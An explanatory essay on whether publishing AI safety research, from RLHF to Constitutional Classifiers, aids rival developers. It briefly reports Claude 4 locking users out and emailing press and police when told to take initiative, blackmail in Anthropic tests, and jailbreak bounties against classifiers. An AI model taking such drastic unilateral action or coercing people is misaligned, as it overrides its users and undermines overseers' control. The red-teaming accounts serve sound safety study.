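# Publishing AI safety research when competitors may benefit without matching the investment

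## What is disputed when developers publish safety research

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish much of their research on how those systems might cause harm and how to prevent it. Anyone can use the results, including competitors in other countries that may spend less on such research. Critics of this openness, mostly in the United States and mostly concerned about China, suspect that American developers are paying for their rivals' progress. Defenders answer that a dangerous system can cause harm wherever it was built, so every developer should have the best safety methods.

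Both sides of the dispute are visible in one case. In December 2022 Anthropic, an American developer, published a training method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Developers at the time tuned chatbots mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of a model's answers, their choices train a second model to score answers, and the developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. In Anthropic's method, people write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a model does the comparing. It reads two answers, reasons step by step about which is less harmful, and picks one, and its picks become the training signal. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), models trained with this kind of AI feedback are less harmful than models trained with RLHF alone, do better on some reasoning tasks, and make fewer things up.

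Two years later the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the idea. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), software can check the answers to some tasks, such as certain coding and mathematics problems, but not to most. For the rest, DeepSeek adopted "the constitutional AI approach", citing Anthropic's paper, and had the model vote on its own answers. The company reports "notable alignment effects" and a significant improvement on subjective evaluations. It did not have to invent the approach or pay for the experiments that first showed it could work. Its account of the method gives no figure for harmful answers and ends with the hope of finding more such reward methods to advance the model's capabilities. Anthropic had presented the method as a way to make a model harmless, but DeepSeek seems to have valued it at least as much for improving the model's performance.

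### What counts as safety research, and what developers disclose

Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, or to detect and measure that harm. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Both definitions depend on the work's purpose, so a single result can serve both purposes. A safety method can therefore produce a capability spillover, which is a gain in the model's general ability or commercial value.

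"Publishing safety research" covers several kinds of disclosure, and they give away different things:

- Method papers describe a technique and the experiments behind it, as *Constitutional AI* does.
- Code and tools let others run a method or a test without building it again. A tool can have a second use: RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that a test of whether a system can help with cyberattacks could also help train that ability into it.
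- Test results record how a particular model behaved. They tell a competitor what to look for, and usually little about how to build anything.
- Safety reports are a developer's published account of a model's risks, tests and safeguards. One form is the system card, which accompanies a model's release. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 disclosed that the model, when testers gave it command-line access, evidence of serious wrongdoing and an instruction to take initiative, would sometimes lock users out of systems or send mass emails to the press and police.
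- Incident accounts describe what went wrong in use. On this subject the United States may have more to learn than to teach: RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American policymakers were still discussing it.

### Public goods, free riding and relative advantage

Economists call something a public good when one party's use leaves no less of it for others and nobody can keep anyone from using it. A published result meets both conditions. DeepSeek's use of the constitutional method did not reduce Anthropic's ability to use it, and Anthropic had no practical way to let American readers learn the idea while keeping it from Chinese ones. An unpublished result meets only the first condition, because its owner can keep others from using it, at least until somebody else finds it or leaks it. A developer can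 therefore choose whether to make its research a public good, while the provider of a lighthouse or of clean air has no such choice.

Free riding means using a good that others paid for without contributing to it. It may be unfair, and it may leave the world with too little safety research, but it does not in itself make the publisher worse off. The textbook worry is that everyone waits for someone else to pay. Suppose a safety method costs $10 million to develop and is worth $8 million to each of two developers. Neither will pay for it alone, even though together they would gain $6 million. If the method is instead worth $12 million to one of them, that developer will pay for it, gain $2 million, and lose nothing when the other uses the result for free.

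A publisher loses by releasing safety research only if a competitor improves relative to the publisher. A competitor can do better than it did before without narrowing the gap. Suppose the publisher leads by six months and releases a method it already uses that saves a month of work. Publication can then shorten its lead by up to a month. The lead shrinks less if the competitor would soon have found the method anyway, and not at all if the method makes a model safer without making it more useful or cheaper to build. If a safety method is slow or expensive to apply, a competitor that adopts it may even fall further behind.

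*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes two risks of joint safety work. Such work may advance AI capabilities everywhere, or it may improve a rival's capabilities relative to the leader's. A government could accept the first risk but not the second.

How much a competitor's small relative gain matters depends on how large a lead one thinks is necessary, and hardly anyone has said how large that is. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough and getting no clear answer. Without a figure, anyone can treat even slight help to a competitor as a loss.

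### How close the competitors are

Much of the competition comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and modify. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American developers mostly sell access to closed models. The latest estimate, in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), measures how long ago a closed model first reached the score of the best current open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 that open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and it was 93 days behind. The estimate covers only public releases, so it misses any models that developers had not yet released. Other methods give longer gaps. The research organisation Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. In May 2026 the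 US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, using nine benchmarks, two of which the model could not have seen in training. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers cyber skills alone. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent, as The Business Times reported in October in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), but that is a difference in points on a single leaderboard and cannot be converted into time. Three to eight months seems a fair reading of these estimates.

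None of these figures shows how much of the catching up is due to published safety research. The most prominent accusation of free riding concerns distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to reproduce its abilities. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models, and so of free-riding on decades of research and billions of dollars of investment. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that several leading Chinese developers dispute that their progress depends on distillation. Distillation works through access to a product, so competitors could keep distilling an American developer's models even if it stopped publishing safety papers. Evidence of distillation therefore tells us little about the effects of publishing.

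### Four claims inside one complaint

The complaint against publishing safety research combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. The competitor uses the published work.
2. The use improves its competitive position, and not only the safety of its systems.
3. The competitor does not invest or publish comparably.
4. The publisher would do better by withholding the work.

People often confuse two objections to publishing safety research. One is that it's unfair for competitors to use the research without investing comparably, and the other is that using it improves their competitive position. The second can hold even when there is no unfairness, since a Chinese company with a large safety budget could still gain ground from a particular American paper. Neither objection is enough by itself to justify withholding research, because withholding has drawbacks too.

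DeepSeek confirms in its own report that it used the constitutional method. The report is at most suggestive evidence that the method helped DeepSeek compete, because the company says that its model improved but not by how much, or whether another method would have done as well. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* observes that OpenAI, Anthropic's American competitor, also seems to use the same kind of feedback to train its reasoning models.

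On comparable effort, Anthropic states that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Anthropic competes with these developers and wants tighter limits on them, and a count of published results is a poor measure of spending. Still, a gap that wide would be hard to explain by publishing habits alone. Chinese research also reaches American developers, though it is more often about capabilities than safety. The report in which DeepSeek cites Anthropic also describes DeepSeek's own training methods, which any American developer can read. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research institute in China introduced deep residual networks, which Bucknall and colleagues credit with greatly advancing deep learning worldwide.

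The claim about withholding is the hardest to test because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. RAND considers the objection that secrecy only causes delay, since China's skilled researchers will eventually find most of what American researchers find. It grants that this is partly true, but replies that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading companies becomes much faster. I think that is right as far as it goes, but RAND's argument is about technical insights in general. Withholding a safety method also leaves the competitor's systems without it during those months.

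### Why publish to a rival at all

A developer keeps most of the profit from a new AI system, while the risks fall on everyone. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) bases its model of technology races on this imbalance. Because a country is exposed to the risks of its rival's systems, it has a selfish reason to care about their safety. The same reason led the United States to share a design for nuclear-weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s.

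Open-weight models are free to use and adapt, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes Chinese ones spreading around the world. When the British and American government institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block work on software exploits or offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had made public but had not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox users in Ohio are as exposed to such attacks as those in Shanghai. The developer cannot take the model back, and the British institute, UK AISI, calls the misuse risk from releasing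 such weights persistent and irreversible.

That risk is more certain than publication's ability to reduce it. Publication helps only if the competitor adopts the method and the method still works after the model is released. Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a better way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not help much once the weights are public. A good test for dangerous abilities could help more if its results led the developer not to release the weights. RAND also raises the concern that better "seatbelts and brakes" would let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously".

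### What the publisher gets out of it

Publishing also benefits the publisher directly, so counting only what competitors gain overstates the case for secrecy. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that outside researchers who repeat a published experiment in a different set-up may confirm a company's internal finding or show where it stops holding. Outside researchers also waste less effort on problems that the company has already solved.

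Publication also helps with recruitment, since many researchers want credit for their work outside the company. The essay cites a former Google DeepMind scientist who complained to the *Financial Times* that the company had come to care more about products and less about releasing research results. A published method can also become the standard that others follow. DeepSeek described its training in Anthropic's vocabulary, and regulators looking for a recognised safety practice can only cite one they have read about.

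The gain in reputation is more contested. Business customers want systems that behave reliably, and a record of safety work is a selling point. One reader of the essay objected that this holds only for everyday failures. A customer has little reason to pay extra for a supplier that lowers the risk of catastrophe, because everyone gets that benefit whichever supplier the customer picks. Publicity can also hurt a developer. Another reader recalled the hostile press Anthropic received after reporting that Claude would blackmail people in tests, and thought the company was being punished for its openness.

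These gains require different amounts of disclosure. A company can build a reputation by showing that it does safety work, while withholding the details a competitor would need to copy it. But outside researchers need most of those details to check a method, and releasing the details to them makes them available to everyone else.

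## When safety methods also make models more capable

A competitor can profit from a published safety method in several ways. The method may improve a model's general performance. It may add little to the model's abilities but make the model a product people want to use. It may cut the cost of human labelling, the paid work of judging and correcting a model's answers. It may also reveal how models work, which helps engineers design better ones.

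Bucknall and colleagues call such side effects "capability externalities". The effects are hard to avoid. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) points out that safety research also makes AI systems more reliable, which customers pay for. It adds that even leaked test results could point a competitor towards research it had not thought promising.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

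RLHF is the standard example of a safety method that also had great commercial value. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as having a robot scramble an egg. An engineer who defines a good scramble in terms of the robot's sensors will often reward something slightly different, and the robot will pursue that instead. The researchers linked this problem to the wider worry that an AI system's objectives may not match people's values.

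Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. Comparisons: a person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one.
2. Reward model: a second neural network learns to score behaviour in a way that predicts the person's choices.
3. Optimisation: reinforcement learning adjusts the system so that it earns higher scores, and clips of its new behaviour go back to the person.

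A formula connects the scores to the choices. If the reward model gives clips A and B the total scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

When two clips have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person will prefer either one is 50 per cent. A one-point lead raises a clip's probability to about 73 per cent, and a two-point lead to about 88 per cent. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions best fit the recorded choices. Because people make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious, the team assumed that they answer at random 10 per cent of the time.

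The original safety paper was already partly about making human judgement cheaper. Its reward model saves money by scoring the system's behaviour in place of a person. Reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to judge all of it would cost far too much. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions with its environment. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of feedback.

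OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that was good at continuing a text but often failed to do what users asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to be trained on. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and optimised the language model against it, much as in the 2017 method. Each stage used between 13,000 and 33,000 prompts, which is tiny compared with the text used in a language model's initial training.

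OpenAI's contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3, which was the same size, 85 per cent of the time. Tuning the largest model took less than 2 per cent of the computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for the tasks OpenAI's customers brought, investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. They published both this conclusion and their method, so any competitor could read them.

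The tuning mostly improved the model's usefulness as a product. On several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation, the tuned models at first did worse than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", and they removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original kind of training. The safety gains were uneven. On tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt told it to be respectful, but no fewer without that instruction, and it was no less biased.

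### Did RLHF speed up the field?

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made RLHF famous and started an argument among safety researchers about whether the method had done more harm than good. One critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic guessed that ChatGPT's effect equalled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. On this view, safety researchers had removed the main obstacle to selling chatbots, since the output of earlier ones kept embarrassing the companies that owned them.

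Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, defended the work in 2023. He thought RLHF had so far mattered little to revenue, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He argued that commercial developers would have adopted RLHF anyway by the time it did matter. He attributed ChatGPT's success mainly to its free and simple chat interface, and to a public that had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3.

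He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI systems for longer and made progress more abrupt once they found out. More ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical ingredients, so somebody had to get RLHF working first. His "wild" guess was that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

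The two sides were closer than they first seemed. The critic was counting AI investment of every kind, some $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was only 2 to 5 per cent of the total. Christiano was willing to accept that. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, and the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, though all of these numbers are guesses.

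Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was hostile to some users when it appeared in early 2023, seemed to offer a test of the critic's argument. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and ended up with a product it couldn't sell. But the critic was guessing about the training, and other researchers suspected that Microsoft had just used poor data.

Christiano's argument that others would have developed RLHF anyway is convincing over years but weaker over months, which is the timescale that matters to a developer with a lead of three to eight months. But most of the dispute is about developing RLHF and releasing ChatGPT, and OpenAI could have done both without publishing a paper. The race that the critic described followed ChatGPT's release, which came five years after the 2017 paper. The papers probably saved competitors some time once they decided to build their own chatbots,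 but none of these estimates separates that saving from the effect of ChatGPT's success.

### Feedback from models instead of people

Constitutional AI further reduced the need for human labelling. Before the model starts comparing answers, it uses the written principles to criticise and rewrite its own, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. In Anthropic's experiments, people still judged which answers were more helpful, but Anthropic no longer had to pay them to compare harmful answers.

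A competitor can benefit from that saving even if it has no interest in reducing harm. The principles can describe any quality a developer wants, so the competitor can replace "choose the less harmful answer" with "choose the clearer answer" and leave the rest of the procedure unchanged.

DeepSeek used constitutional AI, a method developed to make models harmless, in training V3, apparently to make it more capable. V3's own votes on answers served as feedback, and the gains DeepSeek reported were on subjective evaluations, which test how good an answer seems to a judge. The votes may also have favoured harmless answers, but DeepSeek's report doesn't show whether they did.

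### What safety benchmarks measure

DeepSeek described its gains as "alignment effects", but that phrase can mean less than it seems to, because common tests of alignment mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was true of a wide range of safety benchmarks. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single weighted combination of those tests on which the models differed most. That combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models, and they used each model's value on it as its capabilities score.

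The researchers then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tended to do worse on safety. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability that strongly hardly differs from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

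| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|
| Reading and science questions used in research on supervising advanced AI | 78% and 89% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | 62% and 79% |
| Avoiding social bias (three benchmarks) | −37% to 33% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals (three kinds) | −43% to −28% |
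| Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −50% |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −88% to −81% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study largely measured general capability. A developer can raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". The strongly negative figures for weapons-related knowledge are expected, because that benchmark counts correct answers against the model and more capable models know more.

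The study compared models, not safety methods, so the table doesn't show which methods help competitors most. Larger models do better at both mathematics and TruthfulQA, so the two scores would rise together even if no technique for making models truthful had ever improved a model's mathematics. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but it remained somewhat worse at translation and some reading tests.

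The study itself contains a similar example in the Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, the score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, which makes it nearly useless for comparing the safety of different models. But a researcher testing several techniques on one model can still use it to see which ones improve the model's confidence estimates.

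Testing whether a method has a capability spillover requires applying it to a fixed model and measuring the model's abilities before and after. Ouyang and colleagues did roughly that for RLHF. For most of the safety areas in the table, the correlations only hint at where spillovers might be. They also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3 70B, and the relationships may have changed as developers adopted new training methods.

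### Publishing research on how models work

Interpretability research examines the inside of a neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. Safety researchers hope it will let them detect, for example, a model that is deceiving its users. In 2023 they debated whether to keep publishing all of this research, partly because designers of new AI systems had started to use it.

Anthropic published a study of "induction heads", which are parts of a language model that notice a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. The papers introducing two new designs, H3 and Hyena, cited that study as an inspiration. Both designs offered an alternative to attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate each word in a text to the others. Doubling the length of a long text quadruples the computation that attention requires but only slightly more than doubles what H3 requires, so H3 would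 let a model work with long documents using much less computation.

The researchers who wanted more caution argued that interpretability would become useful for safety and for capabilities at the same time. A tool that explains a model well enough to reveal deception would probably also help engineers improve the model. They pointed out that far more people work on capabilities than on safety, and that capabilities are the easier problem, so a discovery useful for both will mostly advance capabilities. The small effects so far did little to reassure them, because a few findings account for most of the impact in this field and nobody can take a finding back once it is on the internet. They proposed sharing results with high capabilities potential among a small trusted group first, and publishing the rest widely.

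Others thought this caution would do more harm than the papers would. As far as they knew, no design inspired by interpretability had improved the leading models by then, and changes that make a network easier to understand often make it perform worse. They also worried that secrecy would keep academics and newcomers out of a young field that needed them. One participant objected that if engineers already have many ways to improve a model, another adds little, while a single workable way to make models safe could be extremely valuable.

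The claim that interpretability has done little for capabilities depends on what counts as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". Its examples include work on attention sinks, words that attract a large share of a model's attention regardless of their meaning. But the paper counts informal analysis guided by intuition and trial and error as interpretability, and engineers often do that without any interest in safety. Those improvements are therefore weak evidence of what competitors gain when safety teams publish.

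The H3 case suggests that papers explaining something basic about how language models work carry the most risk, because they can inspire new designs. The induction-heads study was one such paper. A tool that checks whether a model is lying is less likely to inspire a new design, although engineers could still use it to find faults more quickly.

### Methods with little spillover

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests helps a competitor less than RLHF did, because refusing to explain how to culture a pathogen doesn't make a model better at writing software. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues found that more capable models were, if anything, slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks. Developers were therefore not gaining that resistance automatically as their models improved. Methods that remove dangerous knowledge from a model should help a competitor even less, since they take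 an ability away.

Training a model to be more useful doesn't necessarily teach it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and when a prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. A developer has to teach the model which instructions not to follow. It can do this with its existing RLHF system by adding dangerous requests to the prompts and telling labellers to prefer refusals. A competitor can learn from a paper about this work which requests to include and how to keep the model from refusing harmless ones, but the paper won't help it much with building a stronger model.

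Refusals still have some commercial value. A company will struggle to sell a chatbot that gives criminals advice or embarrasses business customers, so a good refusal method may let a competitor release a product sooner. But this benefit is limited, especially for developers of open-weight models, whose users can train the refusals away.

Safety methods that don't make models more capable are also less likely to be adopted. Ouyang and colleagues warned that developers might not adopt a safety technique that makes their models perform worse, and a technique with no commercial benefit has a milder version of this problem. RLHF spread because it made models people wanted to use. A developer that publishes a better way to refuse dangerous requests gives away less of its lead, but it can't count on competitors to adopt the method out of commercial interest.

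## How much of a safety method a publication transfers

To use a published safety method, a competitor still has to turn the paper into a working safeguard. Its engineers have to understand the method, implement it, find or generate training data, and connect the safeguard to the company's products. The company then has to pay for computing power for as long as the safeguard runs. The paper provides most of the understanding and shortens the engineering, but it does much less to reduce the running costs.

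Suppose a safeguard costs its inventor $20 million in research, $5 million to build into products and $3 million a year to run. Over three years the inventor spends $34 million. A competitor that works from the paper skips the research and spends $14 million. Publication removes the one-off research cost for every reader, but each developer that uses the safeguard still pays its own running cost every year.

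The competitor gains $20 million only if it would otherwise have done the same research. In that case, publication frees the money for something else, possibly capabilities. If the competitor never meant to spend anything on safety, the paper saves it nothing, and adopting the method costs it $14 million.

The example also assumes that the paper contains everything the competitor needs. Some of what engineers know is tacit knowledge, unwritten know-how that people pass on mainly by working together. When a method depends on it, a reader has to repeat part of the research or get help from somebody who has done it.

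### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Much of the evidence on how safety know-how passes between rivals comes from nuclear weapons. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied four cases in which the United States could have helped another nuclear power protect its arsenal against accidents, theft and unauthorised use. Three of the cases concern a device called a permissive action link (PAL).

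A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Without the code, a thief or a rogue officer should be unable to arm the weapon and set it off. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, partly because it feared that somebody might use the nuclear weapons it kept in allied European countries without the president's permission. It also had a reason to want PALs on Soviet weapons, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would probably have hit American cities.

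The first permissive action links on nuclear weapons were little more than combination locks, and a competent weapons engineer who heard the idea could work out the rest. Later versions used longer codes and shut down after a few wrong guesses. Designers also built them deep into the warhead, so that a thief could not simply cut the lock off. To help another country fit one of these, American engineers would have had to discuss how that country's warheads worked, and would probably have revealed something about their own.

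In Ding's theory, a simple safeguard can spread through general information, such as a speech, but a complex one requires tacit knowledge, so engineers from rival countries have to work together. They will do that only if each side trusts the other not to use the meetings for spying or sabotage. Ding therefore expects rivals to share complex safeguards only when their scientists already have good working relations.

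### Ding's four cases

The Soviet case ran from 1961 to 1963. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the new locks in a public speech. American scientists also raised them with Soviet colleagues at a Pugwash conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. The United States asked for nothing in return. The Soviet Union later put coded locks on its own weapons, and Ding counts the transfer as a success. This case is the closest of the four to publishing a paper, because anyone could learn the idea and the recipient did its own engineering. It is harder to say how much the American information mattered, because Soviet leaders had their own reasons to stop an officer from launching a missile without orders and might have developed locks without help.

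The United States did not share PALs with China from 1990 to 1999. American and Chinese weapons scientists were only beginning to know each other, and the locks had become much more complex by then. From 1994 the two countries' laboratories ran an exchange on arms control and the protection of nuclear material, but it did not cover the locks. In RAND's reading, the lack of earlier contact impeded cooperation with both China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

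Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that terrorists might get hold of one, so they had a strong reason to help. They paid for training and physical security, but by 2003, when Ding's case ends, they had not provided PALs. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a backdoor that would let the United States disable their weapons. According to RAND, American policymakers feared that better control over launches would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness, which would be an example of risk compensation.

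The United States managed to share complex safeguards with Russia from 1994 to 2007. The two governments agreed in 1994 to exchange information on the safety and security of warheads, a wider subject than locks. Their scientists already knew each other. American and Soviet scientists had jointly measured nuclear tests on each other's territory in 1988, and the heads of the main American and Russian weapons laboratories had exchanged visits in 1992. The two sides agreed in advance on what they could discuss and mostly kept to procedures and general techniques instead of particular warhead designs, which limited what either could give away by accident.

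### How well the cases support the theory

The study has only four cases, and the United States was the sender in all of them. Only one case involved a simple safeguard, so the study can't separate the effect of simplicity from other conditions particular to the Soviet Union in 1962. For complex safeguards, the theory depends on comparing Russia with China and Pakistan, but the three countries differed in much more than how well their scientists knew the Americans.

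Domestic politics and law explain much of the same pattern. After the Soviet collapse, Russia was short of money, and Congress was willing to pay to keep Russian weapons out of the wrong hands. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids recognised nuclear powers to help other countries make nuclear weapons, and Pakistan was not a recognised power, so American officials had a legal reason to refuse. The exchange with China ended after a congressional committee published the Cox Report in May 1999, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and friendlier relations between the scientists would probably not have saved it. But the report cannot by itself explain why the two countries had not shared the locks in the previous nine years.

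American and Chinese scientists did have some history together. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that their cooperation began after the political opening of the early 1970s and soon extended to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety. Ding can reply that these contacts were mostly civilian and that fitting a lock to a warhead requires contact between weapons designers. That seems right, but it means the relationships have to be quite specific to the job.

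Later events in China fit the view that cooperation depends on both scientists' relationships and politics. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a programme of joint technical work between 2014 and 2020, partly on security against nuclear terrorism, that built on long relationships between scientists. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Strategic competition has since derailed their official cooperation, according to NTI, an American non-profit organisation, although experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. The scientists' relationships outlasted the official programme but could not keep it going. Ding's cases are better evidence that complex safeguards are hard to pass on without working contact than that such contact is enough.

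Backdoors are less of a concern when a method is published than when finished equipment is transferred. A country that builds its own lock from a general description controls every part of it. Similarly, a Chinese developer that reads an American safety paper and writes its own code controls that code. It would have good reason to worry about a backdoor if it instead routed its users' conversations through an American company's safety service.

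### Written principles and testing tools

AI safeguards also range from simple to complex. A written set of principles, such as the one behind constitutional AI, is at the simple end. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes such a list for chemical weapons. It permits explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, for example, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A competitor can translate the list in an afternoon and check every line for hidden purposes.

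The list does nothing until somebody trains a model on it, and another developer will usually want to change it. The Chinese company Alibaba's list for its Qwen3Guard safety models includes violence and self-harm, as most such lists do. It also includes politically sensitive topics, which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines as deliberate falsehoods about government actions or historical events that could deceive the public.

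Some developers withhold even the list of principles. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) omits its principles because they contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour and sample conversations that people could misuse. It describes their format in enough detail for others to write their own, so readers get the idea but have to redo the drafting.

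An open-source testing tool takes more work to use. Inspect, which UK AISI released in May 2024, is a free program for testing AI models. The user supplies the tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs the test and records the results. A competitor that downloads it avoids months of routine programming. Because the code is public, the competitor's engineers can also check that it doesn't send their results to UK AISI.

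But a developer using Inspect still has to know what to test for and how to interpret the results. Testers often keep the most sensitive tasks private, partly to keep the answers out of models' training data, and a competitor would have to write its own versions with help from biologists or security experts. Its testers would also need to know how to get a model to do its best, which they learn largely through practice, because a clumsy test can make a dangerous model look harmless. The costs also recur because every new model needs another round of tests.

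### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are harder to reproduce than either. A classifier here is a second model that watches the conversation between a user and the main model and blocks it if it turns dangerous. It leaves the main model unchanged. Sharma and colleagues built the system in five steps:

1. Rules: they wrote down which content to permit and which to forbid.
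2. Examples: a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote questions covering each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Variation: they had models translate and rephrase the examples, and invent new attempts to get around the safeguard.
4. Training: one classifier learned to judge the user's question and another the model's answer.
5. Thresholds: they chose how suspicious an exchange had to look before the system blocked it.

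The classifier for answers runs while the main model is writing. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The prototype was so cautious that it would have refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site, which no company could tolerate. Anthropic invited outside testers to try to break it and paid them a total of $95,000. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to most or all dangerous questions in a field.

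Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version. They expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and used a smaller model as the classifier. They tested it with automated attacks designed to extract information about chemical weapons, including kinds of attack that were not in the classifiers' training data. The attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the main model alone and less than 5 per cent of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 sampled, and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent.

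A competitor can learn from the prototype's failure as well as from the later success. It could save months by knowing from the start that a list of forbidden content isn't enough, and that it should put as much effort into describing what is harmless.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak for the 2025 safeguard, and that further testing exposed two broad kinds of attack that it handled badly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described a redesigned system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026, a year after the first paper. A company that had faithfully copied the 2025 design now had a safeguard with publicly known weaknesses and had to pay for an upgrade.

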